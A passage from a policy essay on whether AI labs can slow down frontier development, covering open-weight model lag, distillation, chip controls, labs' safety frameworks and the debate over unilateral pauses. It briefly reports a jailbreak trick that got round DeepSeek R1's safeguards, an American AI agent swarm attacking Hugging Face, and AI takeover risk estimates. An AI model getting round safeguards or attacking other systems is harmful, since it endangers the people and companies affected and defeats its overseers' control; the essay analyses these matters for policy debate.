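The LessWrong post supports the first reason. For each score on each benchmark, it counts the months between the first closed model to reach that score and the first open one. By this measure, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The data are patchy. Developers reported some of the older scores themselves, and Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the judgements about which comparisons to include, although humans overruled some of them. Faults at the outside companies that hosted open models for private tests may also have lowered those models' scores. Even so,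 the longer figure is probably the better guide to ordinary work, since few customers' problems resemble a public benchmark.

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. It was further behind in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up. But AISI had tested only two recent open models, on networks without active defenders. It also warned that the result didn't show whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

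*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a test of Kimi K3, a leading open model, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, which no open model had done in AISI's earlier tests, and its safeguards did not intervene.

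Epoch's October figure, which is based on GLM-5.3, is at the upper end of AISI's range. The two groups used different tests, so this is only weak evidence that the cyber gap has widened again.

### What followers take from leaders

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, so it is surprising that open models are so close behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three explanations, two of which depend on the leaders.

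Epoch doubts that poorer labs invent better methods faster than rich labs, which can pay more for researchers and run more experiments. But poorer labs can copy methods that others have shown to work. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model to reason step by step, in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 matched several of o1's scores about four months later. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. A copied method still needs a new training run, though, and rich labs can copy from poor ones too, especially when the poor ones publish their models.

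The third explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with a small open-weight model from Meta. The model initially solved under 1 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. Training on questions and correct answers raised this to 3 per cent, but training on worked solutions from GPT, Claude or Gemini models raised it to between 52 and 55 per cent. Worked solutions helped much less on a harder set, where the model solved 12 to 16 per cent after training on them and 11 per cent after training on answers. Summaries of the stronger model's reasoning also helped, though less than the full text. A lab can therefore make distillation less effective by hiding its models' reasoning, but it can't prevent distillation while selling access to the models.

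Anthropic says Chinese companies have used distillation on a large scale. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports the accusation that three developers generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax. When a new Claude model came out during this campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. If Anthropic identified the traffic correctly, followers can start learning from a new frontier model within a day of its release.

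Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that the practice had spread from research into mainstream industry. In one project, university researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

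Each side has an interest in its answer, since Washington has threatened sanctions over the practice. The record somewhat favours the second view. Z.ai was not among the three companies Anthropic accused in February, yet it made GLM-5.2, which CAISI thought was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. This does not prove that Z.ai didn't use distillation, because Anthropic could list only the misuse of Claude that it had detected. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains the company's results more simply, saying that Z.ai has been building these models for longer than almost anyone and is very good at it.

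Epoch guesses that distillation lets a follower reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The follower still has to do much of its own reinforcement learning, because a model learns to reason in many situations partly by trial and error. The Decoder suggests that relying on distillation may explain why Kimi K3 failed at the hardest exploits. That would fit Epoch's view, but nobody outside Moonshot knows how the company trained the model.

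If followers depend even partly on leaders, a slowdown by the leaders would eventually slow them too. During a pause in training, the leaders' existing models would stay on sale, so followers could keep closing the gap for a while. As they got closer, they would have less to copy and would need to do more of their own research, with less computing power than the leaders have. A leader that slowed down could therefore lose much of its lead over open models without falling behind them.

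One lab also can't remove the help by itself. If Anthropic stopped releasing models, Chinese developers could learn from OpenAI's and Google's. The investment firm Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes every Western frontier advance as another teacher for Chinese labs. Only a slowdown by all the leading labs would stop them from getting new models to learn from. The effect has never been properly tested, because the delays of 2026 lasted only weeks and other American labs kept releasing models throughout.

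Withholding a finished model is the mildest kind of slowdown, but it may do the most to preserve a lead, because it denies distillers the model's outputs while the lab's own researchers keep working. Once customers have access, distillers can usually get it too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a model of its Fable or Mythos class, the company's most capable.

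### Who still gives models away?

Publishing weights is a business decision, and companies keep reversing it. Meta released its Llama models with open weights, and in July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". After Llama 4 disappointed, Meta reportedly discussed whether to abandon its largest open model for a closed one. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark without downloadable weights. Meta planned to offer open versions eventually, and its later Muse Glimmer has open weights, but its strongest model, Muse Wonder Full, remains closed.

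Commercial interest could explain why Meta changed course. A company that is behind loses few sales by publishing its model, and doing so puts pressure on the leaders' prices. Once people would pay frontier prices for its model, publishing it means giving up more revenue. If that is why Meta changed, other developers may stop publishing their best models as they catch up, and the best freely available models would then improve more slowly.

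Chinese developers have mostly kept their models' weights open so far. DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of their leading models, and Moonshot scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for 11 days after the model's launch. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1. But Alibaba has shown signs of moving the other way, and Epoch lists its Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's own service. France's Mistral released Mistral 7B in 2023 and Mixtral 8x22B in 2024 with no restrictions on use, but Mixtral 8x22B scored below the original GPT-4, which was a year older.

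In August the open-weight developer Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A lab that trails its rivals can evidently restrain itself too, at least briefly. It is less clear how much the delay achieved, since anyone with the weights can undo many controls. On 29 October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A closed lab could have responded by restricting the model, but Z.ai could not because it had already published the weights.

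### Is openness worth the risk?

Zuckerberg's complaint about concentrated power, in his August essay *The Future is for Everyone*, has some merit. A closed lab's customers depend on its prices and rules, and can suddenly lose access to a model. AISI, which takes the dangers of open models seriously, points out that people can run them privately, adapt them to their needs and rely on them not to change. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also needs access to the weights.

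Open-weight models can also help defenders. Axios points out that models with strong hacking skills can bring huge gains to defenders as well as attackers. A company that runs an open model privately also doesn't have to send details of its security weaknesses to a lab.

Open-weight models might make a coordinated slowdown easier to accept for people who suspect the leading labs of protecting their own position. Free models a few months behind would limit how much those labs could charge during the slowdown.

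Zuckerberg also argued in his 2024 essay that openness makes models safer because more people examine them. This is much less true of weights than of ordinary software, whose maker can send every user a fix. Outsiders may find a dangerous ability only after the weights are released, when the developer can no longer remove it from the copies. Publishing weights does spread power more widely, but still unevenly, because the strongest models remain closed and large open ones need expensive hardware.

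People who argue that restraint is futile, because a free model will soon do whatever a cautious lab refuses to sell, are largely right about abilities that open models already have. But delaying new abilities by even a few months is useful. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A lab can lengthen that period by giving defenders early access and delaying general release, particularly if distillers have to wait as well.

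The futility argument also concerns only what outsiders do with a model. The attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei began inside a lab. OpenAI can reduce the risk of another such attack by slowing down and fixing its systems, no matter how many people have downloaded GLM-5.3.

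## Can a slowdown survive new competitors?

Even if all the leading labs slowed down together, other companies could catch up. Some are only months behind. Others don't exist yet, and their future founders may be working at the leading labs now. How long a slowdown can last depends on the size of the lead and on how fast the others can advance without the leaders' help.

### How long a lead lasts

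If the leaders are m months ahead of a follower and slow down to a fraction r of full speed while the follower does not slow down, their lead shrinks by 1 − r months each month. The follower catches up after m/(1 − r) months. A four-month lead therefore lasts eight months if the leaders work at half speed and four months if they stop completely. A six-week delay uses up 1.5 months of a lab's lead, or less if the lab continues other research.

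The follower may not reach full speed on its own, since it learns partly from the leaders' models and methods. If it moves at a fraction f of that speed, the time becomes m/(f − r). The table shows how many months a four-month lead would last.

| Leaders' speed | Follower at 100% | Follower at 85% | Follower at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Half speed | 8 | 11.4 | 20 |
| Three-quarter speed | 16 | 40 | No limit |

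Without new frontier models to learn from, the follower might manage only 70 per cent of full speed. The lead would then last 20 months if the leaders slowed to half speed, but less than six months if they stopped completely. Twenty months may be an overestimate, because leaders at half speed would still release some new models. If those models let the follower reach 85 per cent of full speed, the lead would last a little under a year.

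Nobody has measured f, but *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives figures that imply a range. The group puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese labs rely heavily on American models and algorithms. By the formula, Chinese labs would progress at between a third and two thirds of full speed on their own.

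The size of m depends on who slows down. For a lab that slows down alone, m is its lead over the nearest American rival. If that lead is three months, the lab can run at half speed for six months before the rival catches up. If all the leading American labs slow down, m is their lead over Chinese labs. Amodei's figure for that lead is six to twelve months, which would let the American labs run at half speed for one to two years even if the Chinese labs kept their full speed.

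### What the formula leaves out

Catching up is easier than pulling ahead, at least for a follower that has been copying. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, and particularly doubts that China would push the frontier much further itself. The leaders could also speed up again when a follower came close. They would still have their staff and chips, and after a long pause they might have a lot of unused computing power. This computing power would help them regain the lead, but AI Futures Project warns that it could also make progress dangerously fast if an international agreement collapsed.

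The formula also assumes that the leaders know how far ahead they are. If a follower has an unreleased model two months ahead of its public one, an apparent four-month lead is really two months, and the leaders can stay at half speed for four months instead of eight.

A lab can lose its lead in the market while keeping its lead in research. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. Its research did not necessarily fall behind by the same amount.

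A lab could lose its lead to theft whether or not it slows down. AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state, so China might get a powerful model soon after an American lab finished it. If a lab slowed down and used the time to improve its security, it could have a larger lead over China when the most dangerous models arrived. Anthropic's pretraining delay, which is partly meant to protect model weights, could help in this way.

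### Companies that caught up

Musk announced xAI in July 2023 and recruited researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others. It raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. It installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in about four months, and brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power in time. Its Grok 3 model, released in February 2025, competed with the best models from OpenAI and Google. xAI had come near the frontier in 19 months with roughly $12 billion in funding, not all of which it had spent.

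The Chinese hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023. About 18 months later, in January 2025, the company released R1, which matched recent American reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Until then, no Chinese company had seemed able to join the four or more American companies at the frontier, according to a commentary from LawAI, a legal think tank. Amodei told ChinaTalk that there were now "three to five companies in the US and one company" in China that could build models at or near the frontier.

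DeepSeek's costs are harder to determine. The company estimated that the final training run of R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, which excludes salaries, failed experiments and chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion. Liang's fund had also bought thousands of advanced chips before the US restricted their sale to China, an advantage that a new Chinese company would not have.

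Anthropic is the most successful company founded by people who left an AI lab. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees started it in 2021, and they needed three years to match OpenAI. In March 2024, after investors had provided or promised more than $7 billion, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on many published tests. The company led the field by November 2026.

Some later founders have raised money faster than earlier ones did, but they have not produced models faster. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in June 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and raised $2 billion that summer. Neither company had released a frontier model by the end of 2025.

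The fastest of these newcomers took about a year and a half to build a competitive model, and Meta took about as long to recover from the failure of Llama 4. A slowdown of a few months would end before a company founded on its first day could catch up. The pause requested in the 2023 letter would have ended that September, two months before xAI released its first model. A new competitor would be more likely to catch up during a two-year slowdown.

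### What a newcomer needs

Newcomers need more money now. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from 2025, guessed that GPT-6 would cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train. That is about one to three years of OpenAI's revenue at its April 2026 rate, so the upper figure looks too high. But most startups couldn't afford even a tenth of the lower figure. Newcomers also have to compete for researchers with companies like Meta, which has reportedly offered one person as much as $1 billion.

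Better algorithms reduce these costs. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, a model that cost $10 billion in computing power would cost about $2.1 billion to match 18 months later. Across Epoch's range, the cost would be between $0.8 billion and $4.1 billion.

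Normally this doesn't help a newcomer reach the front, because the leaders use the same improvements and spend more to build something better. If the leaders stop, their best model stays the same and gets cheaper to match every month. xAI needed 19 months to reach the frontier while other labs kept advancing, but its Grok-2 model beat the original GPT-4 on xAI's own published tests after 13 months. If all the other labs had stopped at GPT-4, xAI would have caught up about six months sooner.

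A long pause may help newcomers in other ways. Researchers who want to work faster may leave, investors may look for a company that isn't holding back, and chips that the leaders no longer order may go to someone else. One of AI Futures Project's proposals would limit the last effect by requiring labs to use most or all of their computing power to serve customers, so they would keep earning money and still need their chips. But a pause would probably slow the fall in costs, since the leading labs discover many of the better algorithms.

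People disagree about how far clever methods can replace chips. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites a Fortune report that Chinese models can handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks on one measurement platform at around a fifth of the cost of American models. But that is the cost of using a model, which is weak evidence of the cost of training one. Astral Codex Ten finds no strong evidence that Chinese developers train more efficiently, because each country soon learns or steals the other's improvements. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, adds that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which need computing power. This suggests that a newcomer can save a lot by copying known methods, but that discovering new ones will be expensive.

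### If AI does the research

Recursive self-improvement makes progress accelerate, but the formula still holds if the follower accelerates in the same way when it reaches the same level. If research speed doubles every four months, a lab with a four-month lead works twice as fast as its follower. If the leader then slows to half speed, the two labs briefly move at the same pace, but the follower accelerates faster and catches up after eight months, as before.

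A four-month lead matters more at such speeds because it might be enough for the leader to gain an ability, such as a new form of cyberattack, that the follower could not defend against. A lab that expects this has a much stronger reason to fear losing a small lead, and its rivals have more reason to fear the lab.

The leaders might also extend their lead, because AI systems that do research run on chips. A follower with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could run far fewer of these systems, so its research would speed up less. Anthropic's paper argues that an advantage in computing power therefore grows into an advantage in algorithms. If the follower could manage only 40 per cent of the leaders' full speed, the leaders could go at half speed and still pull further ahead.

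Limits on using AI for research could reverse this advantage if they applied only to the leaders. AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If American labs are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, they would be doing research with weaker models than China's newest. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would avoid this problem if the lead were longer than three months.

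### How far behind is China?

American politicians cite China more often than any other competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the US can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

Estimates of China's lag vary. The AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months is at the low end, somewhat below Amodei's. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks China is so far behind that the West could pace itself without losing its lead. Astral Codex Ten says the US has about ten times as much computing power as China, which it equates to a lead of one to two years.

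The last estimate is longer than the lag most observers see in the models themselves. Anthropic attributes the small gap between Chinese and American models to China's talented researchers, loopholes in American export rules, and distillation. It thinks the US might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes and stopping the distillation, the same range that Astral Codex Ten gets from computing power. If both are right, the loopholes and distillation have eliminated at least half the lead that American chips would otherwise provide. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

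The size of the US advantage in chips depends on what is counted. Kumari cites a White House figure that the US has 74 per cent of the world's computing power, which is less than three times as much as all other countries combined. According to an analysis cited by Anthropic, Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. That comparison covers only the two companies' annual output and leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese labs have bought, smuggled or rented.

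### Can chip controls protect the lead?

The US restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic's head of national security policy told a Senate committee that access to these products was the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025).

Astral Codex Ten reports projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power the US and China would add in 2026. The US would add 31 times as much as China without chip smuggling, but 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the US allowed sales to China of a leading chip then under discussion, the ratio would fall to about two. By comparison, Astral Codex Ten estimates that the main American safety bills of the time would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage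 to about 9.8.

Those bills asked for safety plans, tests and reports, and a slowdown would set labs back more than that. A six-week delay would use up an eighth of a twelve-month lead, or a quarter of a six-month lead. Still, someone who opposes a six-week delay because of China should worry even more about chip sales. David Sacks, who warned in September that slowing down helps adversaries, had earlier worked to loosen export controls, according to a New York Times report that Astral Codex Ten quotes.

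The controls have large gaps. Chinese companies can rent American chips remotely in Southeast Asian data centres, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Stricter enforcement could provoke Beijing into restricting exports of rare earths, which the US needs for precision-guided missiles and drones. American data centres also rely on many Chinese components.

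China apparently wants to make its own chips whether or not the US sells it any, though some people argue that export controls only push it to do so. Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chip, but NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided buying it in order to develop its own industry.

Controls also work slowly, because they don't remove chips that Chinese labs already have. Kumari reports that Amodei expects his proposed measures, which include tighter security at AI companies, to widen the lead over three to five years. Those measures can do little for a lab deciding whether to slow down this winter. They also wouldn't protect a slowdown indefinitely, since China hopes to catch up in chip production in about ten years, according to Astral Codex Ten.

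### Does a lead make room for caution?

Amodei values a large lead partly because it gives democracies room to slow down. Anthropic's paper describes the alternative as a neck-and-neck race in which companies release models without prudent tests and governments hesitate to regulate them. Such a race could make labs in both countries less careful.

Amodei's argument also depends on Chinese labs being more dangerous. He writes that they "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). Anthropic's paper says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. It also cites a government test in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests after testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

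These figures are good evidence that Chinese models are easier to misuse. They are much weaker evidence about whether a Chinese lab would lose control of its own agents, and the swarm that attacked Hugging Face was American.

A lead also helps safety only if someone uses it to slow down, and each month of it can be used only once. AI Futures Project thinks slowing down is most valuable late, when models are more dangerous but can also do more of the safety research. Its members agree that aggressive pacing should start by the time labs would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now. Waiting would save the lead for later, but a government that waited might never act, or might realise too late that it should have.

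As an example, the group supposes that racing at full speed brings a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that strict safety rules could lower this to about 40 per cent while the US stayed ahead of China. In such a case, using a lead to improve safety could be well worthwhile and still leave an enormous risk.

### A gift to Beijing?

Critics reply that any slowdown is a mistake. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win by producing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. Leavy notes that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months, which gives China influence in developing countries.

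The point about influence is fair, but a slowdown at the frontier need not make that problem worse. Amodei's proposed law would cover only frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so smaller American developers could keep publishing models. The point about superintelligence is stronger, though Amodei already says that American companies shouldn't slow down by more than their lead. To show that his plan would let China win, a critic would have to argue that the lead is much shorter than he thinks, or that American labs couldn't speed up again in time.

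Some of the people who made this argument popular also gained from it. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI and now Meta's chief AI officer, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who used the danger of Chinese domination to argue against safety regulation. The danger may be real despite their interests, but Amodei, who also has commercial interests, draws a different conclusion from the same rivalry.

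A larger American lead might provoke China. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that warned Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to AGI. He writes that a huge lead could look to China like "a closing window". *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks Americans to imagine being about six months behind an increasingly secretive China that refuses to discuss AI governance. According to Alberto, Chinese state media have already described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony".

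### A lead in what?

All of this assumes that the country with the best model gains power over the others, which Bauschard doubts. A country needs factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers to turn a better model into a fleet of drones, and China is strong in several of these. He thinks a lead matters only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter, and only if it lasts beyond the next model release.

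In ChinaTalk's *AI Race*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, argues that countries become dominant by making good use of technologies that affect the whole economy. The interview gives the example of the American car industry, whose factories helped produce tanks and planes in the Second World War. On this view, a six-week delay in training matters much less than how quickly hospitals, factories and armies learn to use the models they already have.

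According to Astral Codex Ten, China seems to accept that its models will trail American ones by a year or two, and hopes to win by putting AI into robots, drones and factories sooner. That plan makes sense if AI improves gradually. It could fail if American labs reached superintelligence while China was still a year behind, because more robots might not help against a vastly more capable system.

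The fear of losing to China is therefore most convincing if a lead of a few months could be decisive. But AI would then be improving so fast that labs would have very little time to find out whether they could control it, and the country that built it first might not be able to. If AI improves gradually, a lead of a few months matters less, so a lab gives up less by slowing down.

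## Should a lab slow down alone, or only if its rivals do?

Long before Amodei called for pacing, most of the leading labs had safety rules that let them relax their precautions if a rival was careless. The rules don't oblige a lab to slow down if a rival does. In autumn 2026, two LessWrong essays proposed other ways to deal with rivals. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in *Against SURA* (2026) that careful labs should wait, then slow down together. Three days later Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI, replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that one lab could stop now and see who follows.

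### Rivals in the labs' own rules

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Under this promise, falling behind is a reason to stop competing. But OpenAI decides which projects are value-aligned and how close they are, so it can compete with everyone without breaking its promise. It was still competing with Anthropic in November 2026, when Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index.

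Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models whenever its own safety measures could not keep up with them. It allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. In a footnote to the looser October 2024 version, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower" its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without adequate ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

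Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic now promises to hold back for lack of safeguards only while it has a significant lead, so it could proceed if a rival were close behind. thezvi wrote in *AI #160* that Anthropic had gone back on previous promises. If American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, the new condition will seldom be met unless a few months counts as significant. Anthropic has since done more than the new promise required, by delaying its pretraining in November.

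OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, calls this permission to cut corners because someone else has. That is a little harsh given these conditions, but OpenAI makes most of the judgements itself. OpenAI said after the Hugging Face attack that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may not last.

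In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It reasoned that some precautions do society little good unless every developer takes them. This applies to some precautions more than others. Guarding a dangerous model against thieves achieves less if a rival's equally dangerous model is easy to steal, but a lab that stops its own agents from attacking other companies helps those companies whatever its rivals do.

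The argument that relaxing adds only a little risk is also weaker when several labs use it. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 to 5 per cent, and each further lab that relaxes adds half a percentage point. If three careful labs relaxed, each could truthfully call its own addition small, but together they would add 1.5 points, more than the entire risk before the careless release. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival limits how far OpenAI can relax, but the least careful lab would still set the standard that OpenAI has to exceed.

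### The case against stopping alone

Alexander coined the name SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", for the position he opposes. He applies it to people who think this is the only ethical course and have no plan for what happens if the race continues. On this view, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if its rivals don't. Its employees should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its competitors. A country such as the United States should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects China to carry on.

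Alexander wants a global pause, preferably one that lasts for decades, and calls this Plan A. Plan C is his fallback if nobody manages to arrange one. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together at the last possible moment, so that they could study alignment with AI systems close to superintelligence. The pause would last as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't take alignment seriously, so a two-month lead would give them two months for this work. They would release their own system just before the others caught up.

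A careful lab that stops for good in 2026 will have no lead to use in this way. If its alignment researchers have quit, they can't help a lab that is still in the race either. Alexander thinks SURA would ruin Plan C while improving the chances of Plan A only slightly, if at all. He believes opinion has swung too far. Until about 2023, people who worried about AI considered a global pause unlikely and prepared for something like Plan C, but newcomers often don't know that anyone took such a plan seriously.

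The debate is confusing partly because many people hear any call for a pause as a call to stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing that the United States and China both stop training new models, while an opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead. The supporter concedes that China might refuse, or might agree and then cheat, which are serious problems with a mutual pause that the opponent never raises.

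In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi replies that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. He accepts what he considers Alexander's best point, that a global pause probably won't happen and many of the ways to avoid disaster therefore involve Plan C. But he doubts that asking labs to stop does Plan C much harm. He thinks an extreme campaign might harm it, but a reasonable one would probably help even with Plan C, though he isn't sure. He also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway.

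They disagree about resignations too. thezvi thinks employees who quit a major lab and raise the alarm obviously draw attention to the danger. The case of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, gives this some support. The writer Jasmine Sun said in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that Coxon's post had reached far beyond the usual audience, and that the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers had shared it. But Coxon was only one of Anthropic's thousands of employees. If its whole alignment team left, the public might pay more attention, but the company would still have its models, with fewer people who knew how to make them safe. The case for quitting is therefore stronger for the first few people than for everyone, and stronger for those who work on capabilities than for those who work on alignment.

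### Can the last few months be enough?

Plan C is only worth protecting if it has a fair chance of working. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, Alexander gave a really good version of the plan a more than 90 per cent chance of success. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander explained that he puts the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent. He thinks a world with a really good version of the plan would be much better than the one he expects, so he estimated the chance of doom in that world at a little less than half that figure.

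That is a guess about a guess, and it covers only the best case. Alexander did not derive it from any estimate of how much alignment work fits into six months. thezvi is less confident. He thinks the plan might work if labs can combine enough temporary fixes for AI systems to take over the alignment research, but judging by the current quality of work inside the labs, he says they would very likely fail to carry it out.

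The labs' own rules are another reason to doubt that a lab would follow Plan C, which requires it to give up its lead when the lead is worth most and its rivals are closest. Anthropic narrowed its pledge to pause when the pledge had become more likely to bind and a rival could plausibly overtake the company. A lab that revises its commitments under ordinary commercial pressure might well do the same when superintelligence is months away.

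Alexander could answer that he also wants people to work on making sure that careful companies will use their lead when the time comes. But that work is unfinished, and a lab that has never stopped when the sacrifice was small gives little reason to believe that it will stop later, when the sacrifice will be much larger.

### A pause that can end

Irving thinks Alexander's argument defeats only a weak version of a unilateral pause, and says Alexander admits this deep in his post. In Irving's version, a frontier lab, perhaps OpenAI or Anthropic, announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't cause others to pause, the lab resumes training.

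The lab also gets to define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects. This makes the pause easier to arrange than one that has to fit several companies, and it disrupts other work less. The lab says from the start that it would like to strengthen the definition with other companies and countries, so that its internal rule could gradually become a common one.

Several of Alexander's objections don't apply to such a pause. The alignment researchers stay, the company keeps earning money from its products, and it can return to the race. But a six-week halt uses up 1.5 months of lead, which the company can't recover so easily and might have used for Plan C.

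Whether that is a good trade depends mostly on how likely others are to join. Suppose a lab has a four-month lead, and each month of lead it keeps until the end and then spends on safety would lower the chance of disaster by two percentage points. Suppose also that a joint pause would lower it by 20 points. The lab would lose three points of risk reduction by trying a six-week pause, whether or not anyone followed, so it should try if the chance that others join is above 15 per cent. With an open-ended pause that nobody joined, it would lose its whole lead, and with it eight points of risk reduction. If any lab that was going to join did so within six weeks, an open-ended pause would make sense only if the chance that others join were above 32 per cent.

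These numbers leave out any benefit from alignment work done during the pause. If a month of that work now is worth half as much as a month at the end, the threshold for trying the six-week pause falls to 7.5 per cent. If the work is worthless and a joint pause would lower the chance of disaster by five percentage points instead of 20, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. Someone who expects any joint pause to be brief and full of exceptions could reasonably side with Alexander.

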